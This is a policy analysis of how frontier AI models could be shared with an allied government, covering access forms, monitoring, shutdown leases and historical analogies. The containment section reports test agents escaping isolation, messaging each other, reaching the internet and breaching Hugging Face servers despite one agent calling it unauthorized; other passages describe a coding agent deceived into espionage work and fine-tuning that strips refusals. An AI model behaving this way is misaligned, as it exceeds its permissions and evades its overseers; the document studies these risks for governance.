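UKUSA barred the partners from giving information derived from communications intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side consented. Applying such a rule to every sentence derived from a model's output would be unworkable, because the ministry's analysts might receive thousands of answers a day. The main danger is distillation, which means training another model on a large collection of these answers. For example, a domestic AI company might ask the ministry for its records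 to train a national model. A model-sharing agreement could let analysts share ordinary answers needed for their work, forbid anyone to train a model on them, and require consent before any working attack code leaves the ministry.

Contractors are a familiar problem for intelligence agencies. Under the 1961 agreement, governments normally passed classified material to each other, but a British-owned company in the United States could receive American material directly if it had the right clearance and the information was releasable. Companies controlled by a third country could not receive classified contracts unless the supplying government made an exception.

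The ministry could adopt the same distinctions. A cleared repair company could work under escort without becoming a custodian, while a company that stored the weights would need approval as one. If a foreign buyer took over either company, that company's access should stop until both governments had reviewed the new owner, because the takeover could otherwise amount to onward sharing without the ministry's decision.

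### Why partners keep their promises

Nobody can say how often intelligence partners break the third-party rule, because a secret breach leaves no public record. The three suspensions reveal little about this, since they arose from disputes over policy or use rather than onward sharing. Known failures have not always led to exclusion. Canada remained in the Five Eyes after one of its naval officers sold the partners' secrets to Russia. According to Just Security, President Trump disclosed a Middle Eastern partner's counterterrorism intelligence to Russian officials in the Oval Office in 2017, and the United States remained at the centre of Western intelligence.

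The partners still have strong reasons to cooperate. Just Security cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who describes intelligence liaison as a form of barter. No agency can collect everything, so each has something to lose if others stop supplying it. The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe's Intelligence Sharing Problem* argues that shared technical infrastructure also makes it hard for Europeans to withhold signals intelligence from the Americans, even if they want to. Legal obligation is a weaker reason to cooperate, since either party can end the UKUSA agreement at any time by giving notice.

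A simple model shows how repeated dealings can discourage cheating. Let v be the yearly value of access to an ally, and g the one-off gain from secretly passing the model on. The ally gets caught with probability q and then loses access for good. If it gives each year's benefit a fraction r of the weight of the year before, it does better by keeping its promise when

g < q × v × r ÷ (1 − r)

The last part comes from adding up all the future years: r + r² + r³ and so on. The value of r depends on how patient the ally is and on how likely it thinks its access is to survive anyway. The following figures assume that the ally discounts each year by 10% and that one breach in five comes to light:

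| Yearly chance of losing access without cheating | Value of future access, in years of benefit | Expected loss from cheating, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An ally that expects to lose access whatever it does has little reason to keep its promises. Arbitrary suspensions therefore weaken the threat of exclusion, and allies have already begun to prepare for them. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* says Sweden's plans for a new foreign intelligence agency probably reflect, in part, less confidence that the United States will share without conditions.

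Onward sharing is also hard to detect. The developer might recognise its weights if another government ran them openly, but it would struggle to spot a copy on an isolated network or a model trained on the ally's records. Intelligence agencies have similar trouble detecting when their reports have been passed on, but a stolen model can keep producing new results long after the breach.

### An ally with little to offer in return

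A mid-sized ally with no frontier model of its own would in one respect be more tightly bound than Britain is in the Five Eyes, because losing access would hurt it badly and it would have no equivalent to fall back on. The United States would be less constrained, since it could cut the ally off with little harm to itself, as it could with New Zealand.

This imbalance makes the ally's good behaviour depend on American restraint. As long as the ally expects a steady supply of better models, it has a strong reason to protect the one it holds. If it has readable weights and expects no more models, it loses almost nothing by being excluded, since it can keep using what it has. The threat of exclusion also weakens as open models catch up, because the ally then loses only the difference between the shared model and the best free one. A hosted account or a sealed copy with a short lease gives the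 producing state more leverage.

The ally can improve its position by supplying something the Americans would miss. Colombia is a much smaller intelligence power than Britain, but it provided most of the useful information on one subject. The cyber agency could report confirmed flaws in products that American utilities also use, or share detailed records of attacks on its own networks. These would be worth less than a frontier model, but they would give some American officials a reason to object if another part of their government proposed to cut the agency off.

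## Keeping oversight of a model that runs abroad

The cyber agency and the defence ministry can promise to use the model only to defend their own country's systems. How well the developer and the US government could check that promise depends on the form of access:

| | Output-only sharing | Hosted access | Sealed copy | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the queries | The developer | The ally, and normally the developer | The ally | The ally |
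| Who can detect misuse of the model | The developer | The developer | Filters in the sealed software, with the ally reading the alerts | The ally |
| What enforces the usage policy | The developer can refuse a job | The developer can block a request or close an account | The filters, and otherwise a contract | A contract |
| When new safeguards take effect | At once | At once | When the ally installs them | If the ally installs them |
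| How the developer learns of an incident | Its own records | Its own records | A report from the ally, or an inspection | A report from the ally |

Even under output-only sharing, the developer can't see how the agency uses the results. The agency could use a report on a flaw in a common router to repair its own routers or to break into another country's.

With hosted access, the developer can see more of how people use the model than it could after sharing the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-linked espionage campaign that used its coding agent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing, so its trained refusals didn't stop them. Anthropic could still catch them because the model ran on its own service.

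Defensive security testing is also the agency's job, so a single query from an honest analyst may look like an attacker's. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a list of the systems the agency is entitled to test. The agency could give this list to the developer. For the sealed copy, the ministry could load the list into a filter on its own network, where the developer would never see it.

Someone outside the ministry would still need to check some of the queries. Suppose the analysts send 10,000 a day and inspectors read 300 a month, chosen at random. If one query in a hundred breaks the rules, the inspectors have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation that month. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is only about 3%, even though the ministry is breaking the rules about once a day. Random checks can expose routine misuse, but inspectors need filters to find rare cases. The ministry might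 accept inspectors from its own country who told the Americans only whether it had kept to the rules.

### How fine-tuning removes safeguards

A model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as its skills. Further training on examples of a model complying with forbidden requests can weaken the refusals while leaving most of the skills intact.

Weakening a model's safeguards takes little money or effort, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a study of open models by a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The study also cites research in which well-meaning users did this accidentally through small, apparently harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the damage. The agency could accidentally weaken the safeguards too when it trains the model on the tax system's old programming language.

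The agency may have a good reason to want fewer refusals, such as needing the model to discuss software flaws. But it should choose which refusals to remove and test the others before and after any fine-tuning. If the developer allows training inside a sealed copy, the approved software could run these tests automatically and block any version that fails. An ally that can read the weights could skip the tests without anyone outside knowing.

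A licence can forbid removing safeguards, but the developer may struggle to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese organisations used Meta's open models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. A developer could enforce a licence more easily against an ally than against an anonymous downloader because it would know who had the copy, but it would still have to discover the breach.

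### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The closest test so far of a developer's control over a government customer took place in the United States. Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024. Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

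President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's services. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from Pentagon contracts and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million. Newsday reports that OpenAI then reached its own deal with the military.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over a model after delivery. In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it thought the department was crossing the company's "red lines".

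Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude was running on a classified military network, the company could not see how the department used the model, enforce its usage policy, alter the model or shut it down. It said it had no "back door or remote kill switch" and that its engineers could work on a deployed model only if the department gave them access.

This is Anthropic's argument, and a senior Pentagon official gave the court a list of ways he said the company could still affect a model after delivery. Anthropic accepted that it could influence a model before deployment. It had already trained special versions, called Claude Gov, with different safeguards for national security customers. It pointed out that the Pentagon could test each model before using it, though testers can miss behaviour they don't think to look for.

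An ally would have the same worry with each new version it received, and would have to trust the US government as well as the company. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation because it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she saw the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government was expected to appeal.

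On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

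Whoever wins, the dispute shows that a usage policy can do little on an isolated government network. If Anthropic's description is right, the company could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits. It would also be unable to check how the allied ministry used its sealed copy unless the parties built monitoring into the software or agreed to inspections.

The case also suggests that a government may reject limits it once accepted. Anthropic says the Pentagon had known about and accepted its restrictions for more than a year. A new defence minister in the allied country could make the same demand as Hegseth, although a mid-sized ally would have fewer alternative suppliers.

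### The control Washington wants for itself

On 5 June 2026, while the dispute was in court, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can stop, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Nobody may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

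The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum, NSPM-11, as a way to manage American dependence on technology that the government doesn't own and can't replicate. Allies depend on the companies that make this technology, and also on Washington's permission to use it. A week after the president signed the memorandum, a Commerce Department directive cut allied users off from two of Anthropic's models. NSPM-11 mentions allies only once, in an instruction to share findings about threats from foreign AI with them.

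An ally could borrow some of the memorandum's wording. If it held a sealed copy, it could reasonably insist on approving every change to the model, because its own staff would install each new version. It could also ask the developer to disclose each change and allow time for tests. But it could not demand that nobody be able to stop the model, because the copy runs only as long as others renew its lease.

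NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. The ally, the developer and the producing state all have reason to want to monitor and correct a shared model. But they may disagree about what counts as a correction. If a new safeguard blocks a dangerous technique but also slows an allied ministry's searches, the developer may call the update a correction while the ministry calls it degradation. They need to agree on who decides such cases.

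### Containing the model at every site

Besides protecting the weights from theft, each custodian has to keep the model from acting on systems it has no permission to use. A model that can find software flaws may find one in the system that confines it.

This happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards reached Hugging Face's systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, apparently to find answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report shows that the intrusion went further than early accounts suggested, with agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories.

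OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet |
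| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Information failed to reach the right people inside one company, and with a model that runs abroad it would have to pass between a ministry, a developer and two governments.

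Woodward and Rogoyski were right to blame poor isolation, but OpenAI's later findings complicate their view that the models only did what they had been told. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. A custodian therefore can't rely on instructions to keep a model within its limits.

The ministry would be safer than OpenAI in one respect, because its whole network has no outside connection. But OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On the ministry's network, a similar failure could expose or damage the classified systems the model was supposed to protect. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity, so the ministry should keep that kind of monitoring even if it asks for a model with fewer refusals.

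Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. The agency could start with the open model it keeps as a fallback. Moonshot warns users that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

If several countries ran copies of the model, each might see only part of a problem. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the breach by comparing what each had found. Some of the login credentials in the agents' files were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the breach. A defence ministry would be reluctant to send logs from a classified network to a foreign company, but it could share cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the contents of each suspicious file or access key. Matching fingerprints would reveal a common problem without exposing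 the rest of the logs.

Other custodians would also need details quickly, to decide whether to keep running their own copies. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. Five weeks may be reasonable for a public report, but it would be far too long for a ministry running the same model to wait.

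It can also be hard to determine where a model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack, but they found another version on 29 July. An alliance would need an accurate list of every copy and fine-tuned version before an incident began.

### What more inspectors could find

Each extra copy of a model is another place where something can go wrong, but it can also bring in more people to look for faults. Hugging Face discovered the July breach before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A month earlier, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test before release.

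If each inspector has a chance c of finding a particular fault, and n inspectors work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each inspector has a 30% chance of finding a fault in the model, four working independently have a 76% chance of finding it between them. That chance would be lower if they all used the same tests. An ally can add most by testing what others neglect, such as how the model behaves in the ally's language or on its old government software.

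Allied governments may also find faults that others would prefer to hide. A developer has a commercial reason to play down a fault, and a producing state may want to conceal one that its spies are using. An ally with its own copy could test the model without revealing the questions, so nobody could prepare the model for them. The producing state also couldn't end the testing if the results became embarrassing, as it could by withdrawing a hosted account.

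However, much of this benefit doesn't require a copy of the weights. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 together. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its models' behaviour in the July incident, and they published their own report. If inspection is the only aim, a secure visit to the developer's premises adds less risk than another copy of the weights.

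The rules for such inspections are still unsettled. RUSI contrasts the American executive order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out the AI Office's inspection powers in published law and lets it appoint independent experts. But the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. They may be more willing to give access to a cyber agency that can't fine them.

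An ally that depends on continued access might also hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Allies could reduce that pressure by agreeing to exchange test results automatically, so that no government had to decide alone whether to raise a problem.

### Who oversees the ally

American safeguards offer little protection to the ally's own citizens. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered Americans, and NSPM-11 refers to the rights of American citizens. The American privacy group EPIC dismisses even the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). If the allied ministry used its copy of the model to search its own citizens' messages, the ally's parliament and courts would have to stop it.

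Overseers can do their job only if they know that the model exists and can see how officials use it. In a May 2020 case about Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the third-party rule, which bars a service from passing on shared intelligence without the originator's consent, must not obstruct independent oversight. For a shared model, the same principle would give overseers access to the query records.

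A parliamentary committee would also need technical staff with security clearances, since few legislators could distinguish a search for flaws in the national power grid from preparation for an attack on another country's. The committee could approve kinds of work in advance and receive regular figures on how often analysts used the model for each. A judge examining a case would need more detail, including what the analyst asked, what the model did and who approved it.

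A sealed copy gives the ally's institutions better access to this evidence than a hosted account does, but gives the developer less. The ministry would hold the records inside the country, where a court could order it to produce them. With a hosted account, the fullest records may belong to a foreign company beyond the court's reach. Anthropic's retention requirement for Fable 5 covers only 30 days, while a complaint about surveillance might take years to reach a judge. The agency should keep its own records from the first day, in a form that its analysts can't alter.

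## Keeping the power to shut a shared model down

If overseers find that the ally is misusing the model, or the developer finds a dangerous fault in it, someone will want to switch it off. That could mean ending one ally's access, stopping every copy of a dangerous model, or deleting the copies and proving that they are gone. Who can do each depends on the form of access:

| | Who can end the ally's access | Who can stop the model in an emergency | Who can show that the ally has no copy left |
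|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only sharing | The developer, at once | The developer | The ally never had a copy |
| Hosted access | The developer or its cloud provider, at once | The developer or its cloud provider | The ally never had a copy |
| Sealed copy | Whoever signs the renewals, once the lease lapses | The ally at once, or the signers once the lease lapses | The ally and inspectors together, if nobody has broken the seal |
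| Full transfer | Nobody outside the ally | The ally | Nobody |

Under output-only sharing and hosted access, the US government can also act through the developer, as it did in June 2026.

A real fault in the model would affect the developer's own copies as well as the ally's. If Washington shut down only the foreign copies while American customers kept using the same model, allies could reasonably suspect a political motive. Washington might reply that it trusts American users more, but that would not show that the model is faulty.

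### Stopping every copy in time

Suppose several custodians hold the same model, and the developer discovers that it has started attacking the networks it runs on. If each custodian stops its copy in time with probability q, independently of the others, all n of them stop in time with probability qⁿ. The figures here are illustrative:

| Chance that each custodian stops in time | Both of 2 stop | All of 5 stop | All of 10 stop |
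|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

Five custodians who each succeed in shutting down their copy 95% of the time would leave at least one copy running in almost a quarter of emergencies. For the group to shut down every copy 95% of the time, each custodian would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

Turning off a server takes minutes, but the warning first has to reach someone on duty, who must check that it is genuine and get permission to act. The custodian also has to know where all its copies are. OpenAI at first missed a copy when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

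The custodians' failures would probably not be independent, because the same warning might persuade all of them or none, depending on whether it is convincing or vague. If each of the five has a 5% chance of failing to shut the model down, the chance that all five succeed is 75% if no two ever fail together and 95% if they always fail together. The developer can therefore improve the odds at every site by sending evidence the custodians can check for themselves.

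How much one missed copy matters depends on how the model does harm. If it damages only the network it runs on, stopping four copies out of five prevents most of the harm. If it can copy itself to other machines, one running copy may be enough to undo the other shutdowns. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

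### Why nobody can prove that readable weights are gone

A developer can check that a particular drive no longer holds the weights by filling the whole drive with random data and later asking for all the data back. If every byte comes back, the drive had no room for anything else. But no test of one machine can show that the ministry doesn't have a copy somewhere else.

Barnett (2026), writing mainly about developers in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training puts copies of a model on many chips and leaves behind multiple saved versions. Even tamper-proof logs might miss weights that someone had extracted through a side channel, such as a chip's power use, and the developer's own staff could do this more easily than an outsider. An ally that receives one finished model has fewer copies to account for, but its staff also have physical access to the hardware.

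Weights shared with a few governments are still easier to contain than published weights. Websites can take down a published model, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this mostly deters casual users, and nobody can recall every existing copy. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights spreading beyond a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had already made another copy.

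Inspectors could look for signs that a hidden copy is running instead of searching for the file. However, Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. A secret copy of the ministry's model might run on one server, without the large building and power supply that a secret training site would need.

A sealed copy makes the problem more manageable. Even if the ministry had a hundred copies of the encrypted file, all of them would be useless once nobody had the key. Inspectors would then need to establish that the key never left protected memory and that nobody had extracted readable weights. They could check the seals on the machines and watch staff destroy the chips. These checks would provide good evidence but not proof, because an owner with physical access can defeat the protection in current hardware.

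Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI. If only ten custodians ever had access to the machines, inspectors could also question all of them, including any who had since left.

The reason for the shutdown determines how long a secret copy would matter. If Washington cut the ally off over a political dispute, the copy would probably lose most of its advantage within about half a year, as open models caught up. If the shutdown happened because the model was dangerous, the copy could remain dangerous for as long as someone could run it.

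### What a 30-day lease gives each side

With a 30-day lease, an ally can keep running its sealed copy for up to 30 days after Washington cuts it off, even if the copy is dangerous and the ally refuses to turn it off. A longer lease gives the ally more protection against a cutoff, but it also means Washington may have to wait longer for a dangerous copy to stop running.

The ally might get much less than 30 days, however. If the developer renews the lease only when it runs out, a cut-off could come the day before. Early renewal solves this. When the developer renews a lease of L days every R days, the ally always has at least L − R days left, and L − R/2 on average:

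| Lease | Renewed every | Ally's shortest notice | Ally's average notice | Longest a dangerous copy can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | None | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | 30 days | None | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 26.5 days | 30 days |
| 180 days | 30 days | 150 days | 165 days | 180 days |

Weekly renewal guarantees the ally 23 days' notice without lengthening the sharer's maximum wait for a shutdown. The developer gives up very little by agreeing, although staff would have to carry renewals to the ministry's offline network about four times as often.

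A lease also limits the damage when a custodian fails to shut down its copy. A sealed copy would stop within 30 days unless someone broke the seal, whereas a readable copy could run for years. If five allies with monthly renewals all ignored a warning, and their leases ended at random times, the last copy would stop after 25 days on average. That is useful as a fallback but far too slow for a model that is already attacking networks.

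Separate rules for political cut-offs and safety emergencies would ease the conflict. The approved software could require two signed permissions to be valid at the same time:

- **A long permission from Washington.** It would last 180 days and Washington would renew it monthly. If Washington stopped renewing it, the ally would have at least 150 days to move to another model.
- **A short safety permission.** It would last three days, and any two of three bodies could renew it: the US government, the ally's own model testers and a third allied government. If two of them refused to sign, the model would stop within three days.

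Washington alone could not use the short permission to punish the ally, nor could the ally alone keep a dangerous copy running. The arrangement would take a lot of work, since someone would have to bring signatures to the ministry every day to leave two days' slack for a missed delivery. The other two signatories could keep staff in the ally's capital for this. Washington might also dislike that two allies could outvote it on the safety of an American model, even though it could still end the arrangement by withholding the long permission.

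### How the fear of a cut-off led to Galileo

Allies may prepare for a cut-off that never happens. In the 1990s European ships, aircraft and businesses increasingly relied on GPS, which the US military operates. According to ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo*, neither GPS nor its Russian equivalent came with a guarantee of uninterrupted service, and independence was the main reason for building a European system.

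EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, examined the case for Galileo in 2003. It cited an estimate that losing GPS would cost European economies between €130 million and €500 million a day. But it thought the United States was unlikely to shut GPS down deliberately, because the American economy would suffer too.

Allies have less of that protection with AI. A global GPS shutdown would affect both Americans and foreigners, but a developer that checks nationality can cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. In June 2026, American organisations were the first to regain access to one of the withdrawn models. An American threat to cut off a hosted model is therefore more believable than a threat to turn off GPS.

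The United States tried to discourage Europe from building Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO governments recommending that Europe not deploy the system, or at least let American forces jam it without affecting GPS. CORDIS's *No need for Galileo says USA* quotes the State Department as saying in March 2002 that there was "no compelling need" for Galileo. Later that month, Frost (2002) reported that EU officials would offer Washington a procedure for temporarily jamming or shutting down Galileo in regions where American security was at stake.

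The two sides then argued over radio frequencies, because Europe wanted to put one of Galileo's encrypted government signals on the same frequencies as a new American military signal. The United States could not then have jammed the European signal without seriously degrading its own, and it feared that an enemy with European receivers could endanger its troops. The European Commission argued that these frequencies gave the best performance. EUISS adds that Europe also wanted to stop the United States from unilaterally jamming European government users. The choice of frequencies would have determined who could shut off the signal, much as the choice of who signs lease renewals determines who can shut down a model.

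They reached a settlement in 2004, set out in EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011). Both sides intended to prevent hostile use while preserving service outside areas of hostilities. Each agreed not to restrict its open service except for national security, a wide exception. If either wanted to change its agreed signals, the other had three months to raise security concerns.

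Local shutdown would also suit AI models. If the developer found that the problem was the attack code a model wrote, the ministry could block that function and keep using the model to search for flaws. If only one site had misused the model, the other sites could keep using it.

The US government also made its own promises more credible. After it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, it said it had no intention of degrading it again and would develop ways to deny the signal regionally, according to its page on *Selective Availability*. In 2007 it went further and decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature, according to an archived page on *Selective Availability*. A later president therefore could not simply reverse the policy.

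Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway. According to SpaceNews, hedging against an American shut-off was a driving political motive from the start, even though US officials spent years explaining that civilians helped to oversee GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude more generally that coercion encourages users to leave, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

A mid-sized ally would probably switch to an open model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copy of the weights, have enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching over. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, so a copy the cyber agency had already downloaded would be a safer fallback than one it planned to download in a crisis.

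### Staying dependent: the F-35

Several American allies helped pay for the F-35 fighter but still depend on the United States to keep it effective. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development. In 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, warned US senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade it independently. The two governments signed an agreement that December.

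In 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code for the aircraft's software. The United States would instead set up a facility to develop the software and distribute upgrades.

The F-35 also needs mission data files, which help it recognise the radars and missiles it may meet. Britain and Australia share a laboratory for preparing these files, but it is on an American air base in Florida. Israel got better terms and can install some of its own electronics and software.

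In March 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians asked whether the F-35 had a kill switch. The Pentagon's programme office said it did not. But Washington could still put pressure on an ally by withholding new data, software and spare parts. The aircraft would still fly, but it would gradually become less effective and harder to maintain.

An ally with readable weights would have more freedom in some ways, because it could run and fine-tune the model, and weights do not wear out as an engine does. But it could not rule out an unwanted behaviour hidden in the model, because nobody can yet read weights the way engineers read source code to look for a hidden weakness.

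### One switch or shared control

If one government controls the off-switch, it can shut a model down quickly. The United States has legal authority over the developer and probably the best intelligence about attacks, and it would not need anyone else's agreement to act. If a model were breaking into hospital computer systems, few people would want to wait for allies to meet.

But that government also gains power over every user, and it suffers little if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that a reported danger is real, H the harm if it is real and the model keeps running, and D the harm from stopping the model. Stopping makes sense when p × H is greater than D. Suppose H is 100 for everyone, while D is 2 for Washington and 20 for an ally that relies on the model to defend its power grid. Washington should stop the model if the danger is more than 2% likely, and the ally only if it is more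 than 20% likely. At 10%, they would disagree even if both were honest and had the same evidence.

Shared control need not be less reliable. Suppose that three governments each have a 90% chance of responding in time to a real emergency and a 5% yearly chance of wrongly ordering a stop, independently of one another:

| Rule for stopping the model | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Yearly chance of a wrongful stop |
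|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 99.9% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.01% |

In this illustration, the two-of-three rule leads to fewer wrongful stops and fewer missed emergencies than leaving the decision to a single government. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful stops but fails to shut the model down in more than a quarter of real emergencies. The two-of-three rule's advantage would shrink if consultation caused delays or if all three governments relied on the same American intelligence. The other two governments would then need access to the evidence as well as a vote.

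The EU faced this problem when it made rules for shutting down or restricting Galileo. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security of systems and services* (2021), the member governments normally decide unanimously what instructions to give. If each of the 27 had a 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object about 24% of the time. In an urgent case, the EU's foreign policy chief can therefore give provisional instructions alone, but must inform the governments immediately. The governments must confirm, change or revoke these instructions as soon as possible, and they expire after four weeks in any event. Officials also hold a yearly exercise and can prepare instructions in advance.

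This would be a good template for the cyber agency's hosted account, which Washington can already stop through the developer. Washington could still act alone in an emergency, but the stop would lapse unless a second government confirmed it by a deadline. Four weeks would be too long, since the June 2026 cut-off lasted less than three weeks. With a seven-day limit, Washington would have had to convince another government by 19 June. The rule would also need to prevent Washington from issuing a new order each week on the same evidence.

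Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. If Washington had to persuade a second government, it would at least have to say what its evidence was. It might be reluctant to reveal how it learned of a danger, but it already shares such secrets with close allies.

### Proposals for an international halt

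*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could use it in an emergency or for a moratorium that might last decades. The paper acknowledges that a halt lacks political support, so it recommends that governments preserve the option.

Barnett describes a possible halt in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict some research and let rival states verify that they were complying. People could keep using existing models. But if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. Barnett thinks this would be very difficult, and that preventing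 the training would be far easier.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful successor. A model that is very good at writing software could qualify even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe itself, so the rules might one day cover the kind of model the cyber agency wants.

Parts of such a system could start soon. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They judged that chips able to report their own location, and models that run only on particular hardware, did not yet have working prototypes. For an AI model that had already spread beyond data centres, they could suggest only research into drastic measures, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

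A halt would be harder to enforce if more allies ran models in their own buildings. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to use large data centres remotely, which would favour hosted access over the ministry's sealed copy. But if the developer turned the ministry down, it might run an open model on unregistered machines, which would be much harder to shut down than a sealed copy at a registered, regularly inspected site.

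Barnett and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Readers who think that risk is remote will give more weight to the costs of the measures they propose. Barnett's group acknowledges that these measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. An authority with the power to stop every dangerous model could also stop a model that was protecting a power grid. If the authority needed its members' consent, it might fail to act.

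Barnett envisages an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. A mid-sized ally might then need Beijing's permission as well as Washington's to keep its model running.

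## Writing the sharing agreement

The cyber agency needs terms from the US government and a developer now, before Washington and Beijing settle the future of AI. Other allies asked for such terms in 2026, but the published results contain little that an ally could enforce.

### What allies asked for and what they received

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after a US directive cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. Over dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the partners could be countries or individual companies, and that nobody agreed to anything. If Washington approved companies one at a time, it could admit the ally's grid operator but leave out the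 agency that inspects the grid.

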